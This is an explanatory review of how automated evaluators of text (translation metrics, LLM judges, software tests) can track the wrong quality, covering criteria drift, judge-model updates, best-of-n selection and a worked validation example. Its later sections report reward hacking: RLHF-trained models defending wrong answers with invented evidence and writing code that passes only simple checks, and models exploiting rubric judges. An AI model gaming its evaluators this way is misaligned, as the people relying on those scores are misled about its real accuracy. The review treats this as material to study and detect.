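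Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the metrics are more sensitive to adequacy than to fluency. Shayegh and colleagues compared translations of the same segment that had equal penalties for one quality and different penalties for the other. MetricX-24's score moved by 0.38 per point of adequacy and 0.26 per point of fluency, although the human total weights the two equally. COMET-22 also responded more to adequacy (0.010 against 0.006).

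The metric trained only on fluency errors used neither the source nor a reference, yet it ordered 70% of pairs the same way as the overall human ranking. BLEU, which compares each translation with a reference, reached 73%. A metric can therefore nearly match BLEU's accuracy on these test sets without checking meaning.

These results don't guarantee that a metric will penalise every fluent but incorrect translation. *In the Blind* (2026) describes an attempt to build reference translations for 16 language pairs by using reference-free metrics to select from 80,063 machine translations. The metrics scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations, and such text was selected on a large scale until the researchers added a penalty for it. Comparing only systems that write in the right language would not expose this fault.

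### Building systems that differ in one quality

If the choice of systems decides which quality counts, changing the systems should change which metrics look best. Shayegh and colleagues tested this without collecting new translations or ratings. They ranked the existing translations of each segment by adequacy, then assembled one artificial system from the most adequate translation of each segment, another from the second most adequate, and so on. They did the same for fluency.

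| Systems compared | Adequacy matches overall | Fluency matches overall |
|---|---|---|
| Original systems | 96% | 76% |
| Artificial, sorted by adequacy | 94% | 53% |
| Artificial, sorted by fluency | 62% | 82% |
| Both artificial sets together | 84% | 59% |

Every row uses the same translations and the same annotators' marks. Only the grouping of translations into systems differs, and changing it turned fluency from the weaker predictor of the human ranking into the stronger one.

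The metrics' rankings changed too. CometKiwi XXL had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics on the original systems, but came seventh on the two artificial sets together, a combination the researchers consider balanced. A version of MetricX that they trained themselves rose from seventh to third.

The researchers present this as a metric losing its advantage once the test stops favouring adequacy, but the metric trained only on adequacy errors rose from fourth to first on the same balanced set. Adequacy still decides more of the human ranking there (84% against 59%), because the researchers deliberately kept the annotators' heavier penalties for adequacy errors. A metric therefore doesn't gain on this set by treating the two qualities equally.

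### The balance parameter

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express the balance of a test set as a single number. The difference between two systems' total scores is the difference in their adequacy scores plus the difference in their fluency scores. When one system scores higher on adequacy and the other on fluency, the larger difference decides which system wins. The balance therefore depends on how large the differences in each quality typically are.

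For K systems with scores x₁ to x_K on one quality, averaging the squared difference over every combination of i and j gives:

average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² = 2 × average of x² − 2 × (average of x)² = 2 × variance of x

The typical squared difference in a quality is therefore proportional to its variance across systems. Adequacy's share of the squared differences is:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

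A β of 1 means that the systems differ only in adequacy, and a β of 0 means that they differ only in fluency. For English–German in 2023, Shayegh and colleagues report variances of 0.31 for adequacy and 0.06 for fluency, so β is 0.31/0.37, or about 0.84. In the example with systems A, B and C, β is 0.99.

Shayegh and Kazemi calculated β for 11 other test sets from 2021 to 2024. It ranged from 0.23 for English–German in 2021 to 0.995 for Japanese–Chinese in 2024. (These values can't be compared with the 0.84, because the two papers report different variances even for test sets they share.) In three of the 11 sets, fluency varied more than adequacy. The lean towards adequacy in the 2023 and 2024 data is therefore not a fixed feature of WMT, and a metric could rise or fall from one year to the next just because different systems entered.

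### Reweighting real systems

Shayegh and Kazemi also offer a way to set β without artificial systems. They give each real system a weight, and each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two systems' weights. Giving more weight to systems that stand out in fluency lowers β, and giving more to those that stand out in adequacy raises it. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so their algorithm finds the most even one.

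Uneven weights reduce the effective number of systems, 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²), where the weights add up to 1. Sixteen equal weights give 16. If four of the sixteen systems share all the weight equally, the effective number is 4. The systems also limit which values of β are possible. In the Japanese–Chinese set, even the pair that differs most in fluency relative to adequacy has a β of 0.41, so no weighting can bring β below that.

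To check that β works as intended, the researchers needed metrics with known leanings, so they made copies of real metrics and altered them by adding each system's adequacy score and subtracting its fluency score in increasing amounts. In all 11 test sets, as they raised β, the weighted comparison more often favoured the copies that leaned further towards adequacy. Near a set's natural β, where the weights stay fairly even, the comparison also remained about as good at identifying copies that followed the human scores more closely.

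The researchers then applied the method to versions of MetricX and xCOMET, a relative of COMET. The ranking of these metrics changed repeatedly as β moved within a narrow range on the 2023 Chinese–English set, but hardly changed on the 2024 English–German set. They picked these two sets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show how often a ranking is this sensitive to β.

Shayegh and Kazemi object to the earlier paper, which Shayegh co-wrote, for calling the imbalance a bias to remove. If the translation systems people build differ mostly in adequacy, a test set with the same imbalance is representative, and balancing it would make it less so. The imbalance would be a bias only if it departed from the true mix of systems, which nobody knows. Shayegh and Kazemi also found that the artificial systems were unrealistic. Putting all the best translations in one system and all the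 worst in another gives each system unusually uniform scores, which distorts tests of whether two systems really differ.

The objection is convincing, and the earlier paper had already conceded that whether to remove the imbalance depends on the application. But users must then choose β, and the same value can favour adequacy to different degrees in different test sets. Shayegh and Kazemi suggest writing a few pairs of translations, one slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent. Users decide which they prefer for their purpose, then adjust β until the comparison favours metrics that score the preferred translations higher. They might well choose adequacy for legal documents, but perhaps not for a novel.

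Holding β constant doesn't make metric rankings stable, either. When the researchers left out one system at a time, the resulting rankings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the test set. The systems must therefore also differ in other ways that affect which metric ranks highest.

### When nearly every output gets full marks

A metric can't get much credit for detecting a quality that hardly varies, however well it detects it. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it lowers correlations for the same reason it lowers reliability. If a metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 3, its scores correlate with the texts' true quality at 0.8 when that quality has a standard deviation of 4, but at only about 0.32 when it has a standard deviation of 1.

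English–Spanish in 2024 is close to this situation. Shayegh and colleagues report that annotators found a fluency error in only 849 of 8,722 segments. A metric that gave every translation full marks for fluency would be right on about 90% of segments, while a metric that judged fluency well could still have a low correlation. Accuracy and correlation would both reveal little about whether a metric can detect bad Spanish. SummEval's fluency ratings have the same weakness, since most are 5 out of 5.

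The problem also affects comparisons of whole systems. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, COMET agreed with people on 83.4% of 3,344 pairs of systems. It agreed on 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs that people's ratings separated at the usual 5% significance level, and on 99.2% of those they separated most clearly. That works out to about 70% agreement on the pairs that people could not reliably separate. The corresponding figure for BLEU is about 60%. The human order of such pairs is partly luck, so even a perfect metric would often seem wrong.

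When only a few similar systems are compared, replacing one of them can reverse a metric's correlation with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues looked at German–English systems four at a time. BLEU's scores correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems that people ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups shared three systems.

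When the systems being compared barely differ on a quality, a low correlation with human scores for that quality is weak evidence against a metric, and a high overall correlation is little evidence that the metric measures that quality. If researchers published the spread of human scores for each quality, readers could see which qualities a comparison could have tested. Where a quality hardly varies, reweighting can't supply the missing examples, so researchers need a test set that deliberately includes texts good on one quality and poor on another.

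## How the quality being scored shifts over time

An evaluator can measure the intended quality when researchers validate it but measure a different one a few months later, which is a form of criteria drift. Annotators may revise their standards, or a developer may update the judge model. The texts can also change, because people select the ones that score well or train models to produce similar ones.

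### People revise their standards as they grade

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria as they grade. In the study, nine industry practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The practitioners had to assess how well a language model extracted names, such as company names, from 100 tweets. They marked outputs good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades.

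Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to failing outputs that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

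Some differences in interpretation appeared only during grading. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades.

Several participants realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades. If a grader doesn't do this, the early labels reflect a standard the grader has since dropped. Suppose someone grades 100 outputs and switches from requiring "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" halfway through. If ten of the first 50 outputs contain one word that isn't a proper noun, those ten have bad grades that the later standard would reverse. An evaluator that applied the final standard perfectly would then agree with only 90% of the labels, while one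 tuned to the first 50 labels would learn the abandoned standard.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. Any change to the prompt or the model could therefore require regrading. But the study was small and each session lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether criteria settle after a few days of grading.

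*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that people became more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs. It also raises the question of whether their criteria had really drifted or they were just responding to those particular outputs. If people have learned what they want, the early labels are out of date, but if they are reacting to one badly formatted batch, the later labels may be less useful.

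A fixed reference text can help detect a change in standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with the same control idea in both. If someone gives the control idea a 5 in the first wave and a 6 in the second, they have probably become one point more generous. A one-point rise in their ratings of AI-generated ideas is then no evidence of improvement. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea from their later ratings. This corrects for a general shift in generosity, but not for a rater who has started to care more about presentation and less about substance.

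### When the judge model changes

Sunkavalli's essay-grading study also compared five older judges with newer ones on the Brazilian essays, which were marked out of 1,000. The weighted kappa in the table is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
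|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction was unpredictable. Sonnet scored more leniently after one update and much more harshly after the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores.

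Updates changed the judges' agreement with people (kappa) as well as their severity in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change. The correlations barely changed, so most of the shift in kappa probably came from the judges becoming harsher or more lenient. The judges may also have changed in a deeper way, since the halo measure fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between the Llama models and rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between the Nova models.

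Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the small Opus shift would take about 100 essays. Saving the old scores helps because a provider may withdraw the old model; Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through this study. Comparing averages can still miss an update that changes what the judge rewards, so tests that edit one quality at a time are also worth repeating.

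All the judges ran on one hosted service, so changes in the software that runs the models could have caused part of the shifts. That would be just as much of a problem for anyone using the scores.

### What selection does to accuracy and fluency

Scores can drift even if the annotators and the judge stay the same. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Measure the judge's score J and the accuracy A in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The average accuracy of answers with a given score is then:

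average A = r × J

The part of accuracy that is unrelated to J averages zero among the chosen answers, because the judge selects only on J. The expected highest score among n answers is a known number, eₙ, which is 1.54 for ten answers. Selection therefore changes accuracy on average by:

gain in accuracy = r × eₙ

The same formula gives the gain in fluency. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with fluency and 0.3 with accuracy, choosing the answer it scores highest out of ten raises fluency by 1.23 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.46. The table gives the gains for other numbers of answers.

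| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.82 | +0.31 |
| 10 | +1.54 | +1.23 | +0.46 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +2.01 | +0.75 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +2.59 | +0.97 |

Accuracy still improves here, even though the judge's score mostly reflects fluency. Reporting the rise in that score as a rise in accuracy would overstate the improvement more than threefold.

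Accuracy falls only if it correlates negatively with the judge's score among the candidate answers. This can happen even when accuracy counts toward the score. Suppose a judge's score is 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × fluency, and both qualities have the same variance. If ρ is the correlation between accuracy and fluency, the covariance between accuracy and the judge's score is proportional to 0.2 + 0.8ρ. When ρ is below −0.25, this is negative, and selection would make the answers less accurate. Such a trade-off is plausible when the candidates are already good, as with the best translation systems, where better adequacy tended to come with worse fluency.

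The formula needs the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which can be much lower than the correlation across a whole dataset. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to have good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to one prompt.

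These results allow a rough test of the derivation. Perfect selection has a correlation of 1, so the formula predicts that a judge will achieve a share r of the gain from perfect selection, which is 27% here. Landesberg measured 21%. Using the overall correlation would have given a prediction of 47%. Ties may explain part of the gap between 27% and 21%, because the judge gave the same score to both answers in about two thirds of the pairs, and the procedure then chose at random.

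### Why an earlier validation stops applying

Selection also changes the set of texts the judge scores. The highest score in a group of ten has a variance of about 0.34, compared with 1 for the scores of ordinary answers. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, the judge's correlation with accuracy falls from 0.30 among all answers to about 0.18 among the chosen ones. The same restriction of range affects translation metrics, but here it results from using the judge. Validating the judge on ordinary answers therefore overstates how well it can rank the answers it has selected.

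Training a model on the judge's scores can make the mismatch worse, because it produces texts that were rare or absent in the validation set. Suppose a judge uses citations as a sign of accuracy. This works well for existing answers because careful writers cite more. Once training teaches a model to add citations to everything, including false claims, they no longer indicate accuracy, but the judge still gives higher scores for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

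In reward hacking, the score used for training rises while the intended quality falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and then score outputs during training. In that work, optimising a model against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered its score from a separate "gold" reward model. The selection formula can't produce this reversal because it assumes that r stays the same however hard one selects. When r depends on the texts, early gains can turn into losses.

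### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

A change in the outputs can also mislead human raters. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

But when the researchers tested factual knowledge on the Natural Questions benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter model's score had fallen from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

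GPT-4's ratings of the answers followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings. Checking GPT-4 against the crowd workers would therefore have been reassuring, even though neither set of ratings showed the loss of factual knowledge.

The crowd workers and the benchmark used different questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that training on conversations made the models less suited to the benchmarks. That could account for part of the fall, but not the lack of improvement on the other knowledge, coding and problem-solving tests. Nobody trained these models on a judge's score, so the study doesn't test the selection formula. It shows how ratings can become misleading once a model writes in the style of a better one.

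### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models with about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a measure designed to predict human approval. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to check it.

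| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | not given here | 18.3 points higher |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run. Annotators are known to miss errors in assertive answers, which probably made this easier.

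The training signal in the programming experiment would have passed an ordinary meta-evaluation. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements. Correctness correlated with human judgements at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated how people checked programs well, including what they failed to check.

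The time limits matter, since people with an hour to read the passage would presumably have caught more errors. The models are also small and old. But both limitations are realistic for much of the human feedback developers collected at the time. The general reward model also came from Chatbot Arena votes, a widely used source.

### Training against LLM judges

Developers now also train models directly on the scores of LLM judges, often with a rubric that lists the criteria an answer should meet. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias includes a preference for long answers and for answers that include claims of their own correctness. Noise averages out over many training examples, but a model can learn to write answers that increase the bias.

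A constant bias would be harmless in this setting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to tell it from reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, the researchers score the model's answers to a separate set of questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge is always 0.1 too generous, the two scores stay 0.1 apart. If its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the stronger judge's falls from 0.6 to 0.5, a constant bias can't explain the change. The researchers also track how many criteria the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects, which helps find the criteria the model is exploiting.

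The comparison depends on the stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and combines their verdicts by unanimous consensus. Requiring unanimity tends to make the reference stricter than a single judge, so a widening gap is better evidence of reward hacking than one present from the start. The panel also uses the same rubric as the training judge, so if the rubric leaves out something important, both scores can rise while the answers get worse. *RubricArmor* cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found this kind of failure in models that met a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers declined.

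A better judge helps, but a model trained against it can still learn to exploit it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced better models than training with judges that didn't, according to a separate gold-standard judge. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B found patterns that exploited much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

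Training on a judge's verdicts can also work as intended when the judge has the evidence it needs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to decide whether answers to factual questions matched a known correct answer. Compared with human labels on 100 answers from each of two stages, the judge's only errors were rejections of correct answers. The improvement after training is therefore unlikely to come from wrong answers that the judge accepted. Short factual answers also give a model few ways to win approval without being right. However, the samples were small. Even if all 100 answers at one stage had been wrong, the true rate of false acceptances could still be up to about 3%.

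### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software tests are automated evaluators too, and developers use them to compare and train coding models. A test can show that code does what it should in particular cases. Project maintainers also care whether the code is readable, has documentation and fits the rest of the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could accept without more work. The four that had passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation problems. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26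 minutes each.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed a real software problem. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the test pass rates.

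Some rejections concerned style or project standards, but others were for code that failed to fix the problem or broke something else. In those cases, the tests had missed failures they were supposed to catch. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI says that the tests in these benchmarks often check for one particular change and may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have had little effect on METR's result, since the maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected valid solutions.

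The gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance shows that the two measure different qualities, but it doesn't show that training on tests widened the gap. If it had, the gap should have grown as models improved. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

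The reasons for rejection show that most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. This also counts against the idea that models are getting better at tests and worse at everything else. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for the agents of late 2026. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments.

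## A validation study from start to finish, and what repairs the mismatch

Suppose a company that sells home routers has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about setup, warranties and returns. The company wants an LLM judge to score the factual accuracy of these answers from 1 to 5. In a pilot, the judge's scores correlated well with those of the support staff, but a judge that scored fluency might have done equally well. The team therefore tests the judge before relying on it. (The project and its figures are hypothetical.)

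### What should change the score

The team starts by writing down what should lower an accuracy score, such as a wrong return period or an invented feature, and what should not affect it, such as spelling, grammar, length or a confident tone. The team also has to name the record that settles disputes, such as the policy page in force on the day of the answer, and decide borderline cases in advance. For example, an answer might give the right return period but leave out that the box must be unopened, and the team has to decide whether that is inaccurate or only incomplete.

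*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has a good example of such a list in its prompt for a fluency judge. The prompt lists factual accuracy, relevance and length among the things to ignore, and adds that "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." Adding such a list to the prompt may not change the judge's scores much, since clearer instructions had little effect in earlier edit tests. But the annotators need the list too, and the team can use it to choose which edits to test.

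The team also has to decide what the judge sees. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judges read an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. When the researchers inserted unrelated true statements into the reasoning, almost all the judges passed fewer answers, although the answers had not changed. The company's judge therefore gets the question, the answer and the policy page, but not the assistant's reasoning.

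Next, two support specialists recheck the staff's scores for 100 past answers against the policy page. If they often disagree with each other, the definition needs more work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises using a judge only when there is too much text to grade by hand and people would substantially agree on the grades, which usually means a kappa above about 0.6.

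### A crossed test set

The team then writes four answers to each of 50 customer questions, 200 in all, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate and fluent or awkward. If the policy allows returns for 30 days, the inaccurate fluent answer might be "You can return your router within 60 days of delivery." The accurate awkward one might be "Router you can to return, until 30 days from delivery." Someone else checks that the awkward versions keep their meaning and that the inaccurate ones read as well as the accurate ones. The judge gives these average scores:

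| | Fluent | Awkward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Inaccurate | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | 4.35 | 3.15 | |

Accuracy is worth 4.0 − 3.5, or 0.5 points, and fluency is worth 4.35 − 3.15, or 1.2 points.

To put an interval on each effect, the team calculates it separately for every question:

accuracy effect = (accurate fluent + accurate awkward − inaccurate fluent − inaccurate awkward) / 2

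fluency effect = (accurate fluent + inaccurate fluent − accurate awkward − inaccurate awkward) / 2

This gives 50 values for each effect. The 95% interval is their mean ± 2.01 × their standard deviation / √50. If the standard deviation is 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for fluency, the intervals are 0.24 to 0.76 and 0.97 to 1.43. The judge's scores therefore respond to errors, but they also rise a lot with fluency, which should have had no effect.

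The fluency effect minus the accuracy effect equals the score of the inaccurate fluent answer minus the score of the accurate awkward one, because the other terms cancel. This difference averages 4.1 − 3.4, or 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and an interval of 0.36 to 1.04. The judge tends to score a fluent wrong answer above an awkward correct one, so the company shouldn't report the judge's scores as a measure of accuracy.

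This could easily have gone unnoticed in the pilot. If 85% of accurate answers in ordinary use were fluent and 85% of inaccurate ones were awkward, accurate answers would average 4.42 and inaccurate ones 3.08. The 1.34-point gap would look reassuring even though 0.84 points of it came from fluency.

In this example, an error lowers the score by 0.5 points whether the text is fluent or awkward. Another judge might lower its scores for errors only in awkward text, so the team should compare the reductions for fluent and awkward text. The interval for that comparison is typically about twice as wide as the interval for either effect, so 50 questions would reveal only a large difference.

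The size of each effect also depends on how bad the errors and the writing are. Changing 30 days to 31 would probably lower the score less than changing it to 60. Having the specialists score the same 200 answers gives a fairer standard. The effect of fluency on their scores should be close to zero, and the effect of accuracy shows how much these particular errors should lower a score.

### Running the tests in order of cost

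The crossed set takes days to write and check, so tests that take less work should come before it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* recommends a similar order. It first adds typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt, and compares the judge with people only if the judge's measurements stay stable. The table runs roughly from least to most work, except for the last row, which applies after each update.

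| Test | Fault it detects | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same answers again | Random noise | A stable preference for fluent text |
| Make trivial changes to the prompt | Scores that depend on the prompt's wording | Any bias that persists across the wordings |
| Predict the labels from length and wording | Labels that a program can match without checking facts | Clues that the program doesn't measure |
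| Correlate the scores for different criteria | One general impression under several names | Distinct scores with the wrong names |
| Swap or alter the policy page | Scores that ignore the evidence | Extra credit for fluency |
| Score the crossed test set | Too much weight on fluency and too little on accuracy | Bias towards features the set doesn't vary, such as length |
| Compare with rechecked labels | Missed errors in real answers, and harsh or lenient scoring | Agreement that comes from another quality |
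| Rescore fixed answers after an update | A shift in severity | A change in what earns a high score, if the average stays the same |

The team should set its pass criteria before seeing any results. It might require the whole interval for the accuracy effect to lie above 2 points and the whole interval for the fluency effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The judge in the example meets neither criterion.

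The team needs to rerun the crossed set and the fixed answers whenever it changes the judge model or prompt. A new version of the assistant requires the same tests plus new labels. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt after studying the crossed results, it needs new questions for the next round, because the prompt may now work only on the old ones.

### Scoring criteria separately or together

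If the judge also scores tone and completeness, an obvious repair is to score each criterion in a separate call. When a model scores several criteria in one response, its earlier verdicts become part of the input for later ones. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, argues that this makes the verdicts more likely to favor the same answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests for a similar reason.

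*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a verdict on one rubric item depends on the other items in the list. On health conversations, 88.7% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts were the same whether it scored the items separately or together. But with up to ten items per conversation, all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Random noise doesn't explain the differences, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

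The interference grew with the length of the list. On research questions, which the model scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. In one example from another dataset, a smaller model rated an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2.

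The paper then trains models to give the same verdicts in a joint call as in separate ones. For Qwen3-8B, the share of research answers on which every score matched rose from 22% to 59%. This makes the verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since separate verdicts are not always better. Before the training, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on the health conversations agreed with GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time when it scored the items together and 72.9% when it scored them separately. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they scored items separately. The health test set had only about 50 conversations, and GPT-4.1 is another model, so these figures can't establish which method is more accurate. The paper says that separate scoring "is not infallible", since a related item can supply useful context.

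Other results are mixed too. In a follow-up test, Sunkavalli had six inexpensive essay judges score each competency in a separate call. The median halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with people instead, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Twelve judges chose the better answer or a tie on each of five criteria. When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls made almost no difference on average. When they also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls lowered agreement for all twelve, by an average of 3.0 points on a 100-point macro-F1 scale.

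These findings are compatible, because separate calls can make the scores for different criteria less alike without making any of them more accurate. Sunkavalli's test shows less similar scores, and Mikhailov and colleagues found no sign of greater accuracy. Their human labels have a weakness, though, because only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it.

The router company's judge already scores only accuracy, so scoring each criterion in a separate call can't fix the mismatch. A company whose judge scores several criteria could run the crossed set with one combined call and again with separate calls, then keep the method that gives the smaller fluency effect, provided the accuracy effect doesn't shrink as well.

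### Quoted evidence and a calibrated scale

Asking the judge to explain its score is not much of a safeguard, because a well-argued explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people some of the judges' explanations without the answers and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, people said the explanation supported that wrong verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2%.

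A quotation is easier to check. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe a method called RULERS that works in three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays fixed for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text, and a program checks that the citations are valid.
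3. A regression, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, combines the checklist results, and a final step converts the output to the scale people used.

The third stage, calibration, adjusts scores to match how people use the scale. Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on essays, summaries and descriptions of data, using four models. RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but the test favored it because the other methods had no calibration. When GPT-4o mini scored essays directly from the rubric, its weighted kappa with human scores was 0.46. Calibrating those scores raised it to 0.54, while RULERS reached 0.71, so calibration explains only part of the gain. On summaries, the same three figures were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.40, and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

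Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, about the size of the standard errors. The main benefit of the quotations may be that people can check them. They also have to come from the right document. A quotation from an essay can show that the essay contains an argument, but a quotation from a support answer shows only that the assistant made the claim, so the router company needs one from the policy page. A program can confirm that the passage exists, but someone still has to sample the verdicts and check whether the passages support them.

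Calibration alone can't repair the company's judge. Any conversion that keeps the scores in order, such as subtracting a point from each or stretching the scale, still ranks the wrong but fluent answer (4.1) above the correct but awkward one (3.4). The regression in RULERS can change the order because it weights several checklist results. But it can't determine which quality the human scores depend on unless the calibration sample includes some answers that are good on one quality and poor on the other.

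Sunkavalli calibrated each judge by subtracting its average error on 100 human-scored essays. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160 on the 1,000-point scale. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration cut that to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

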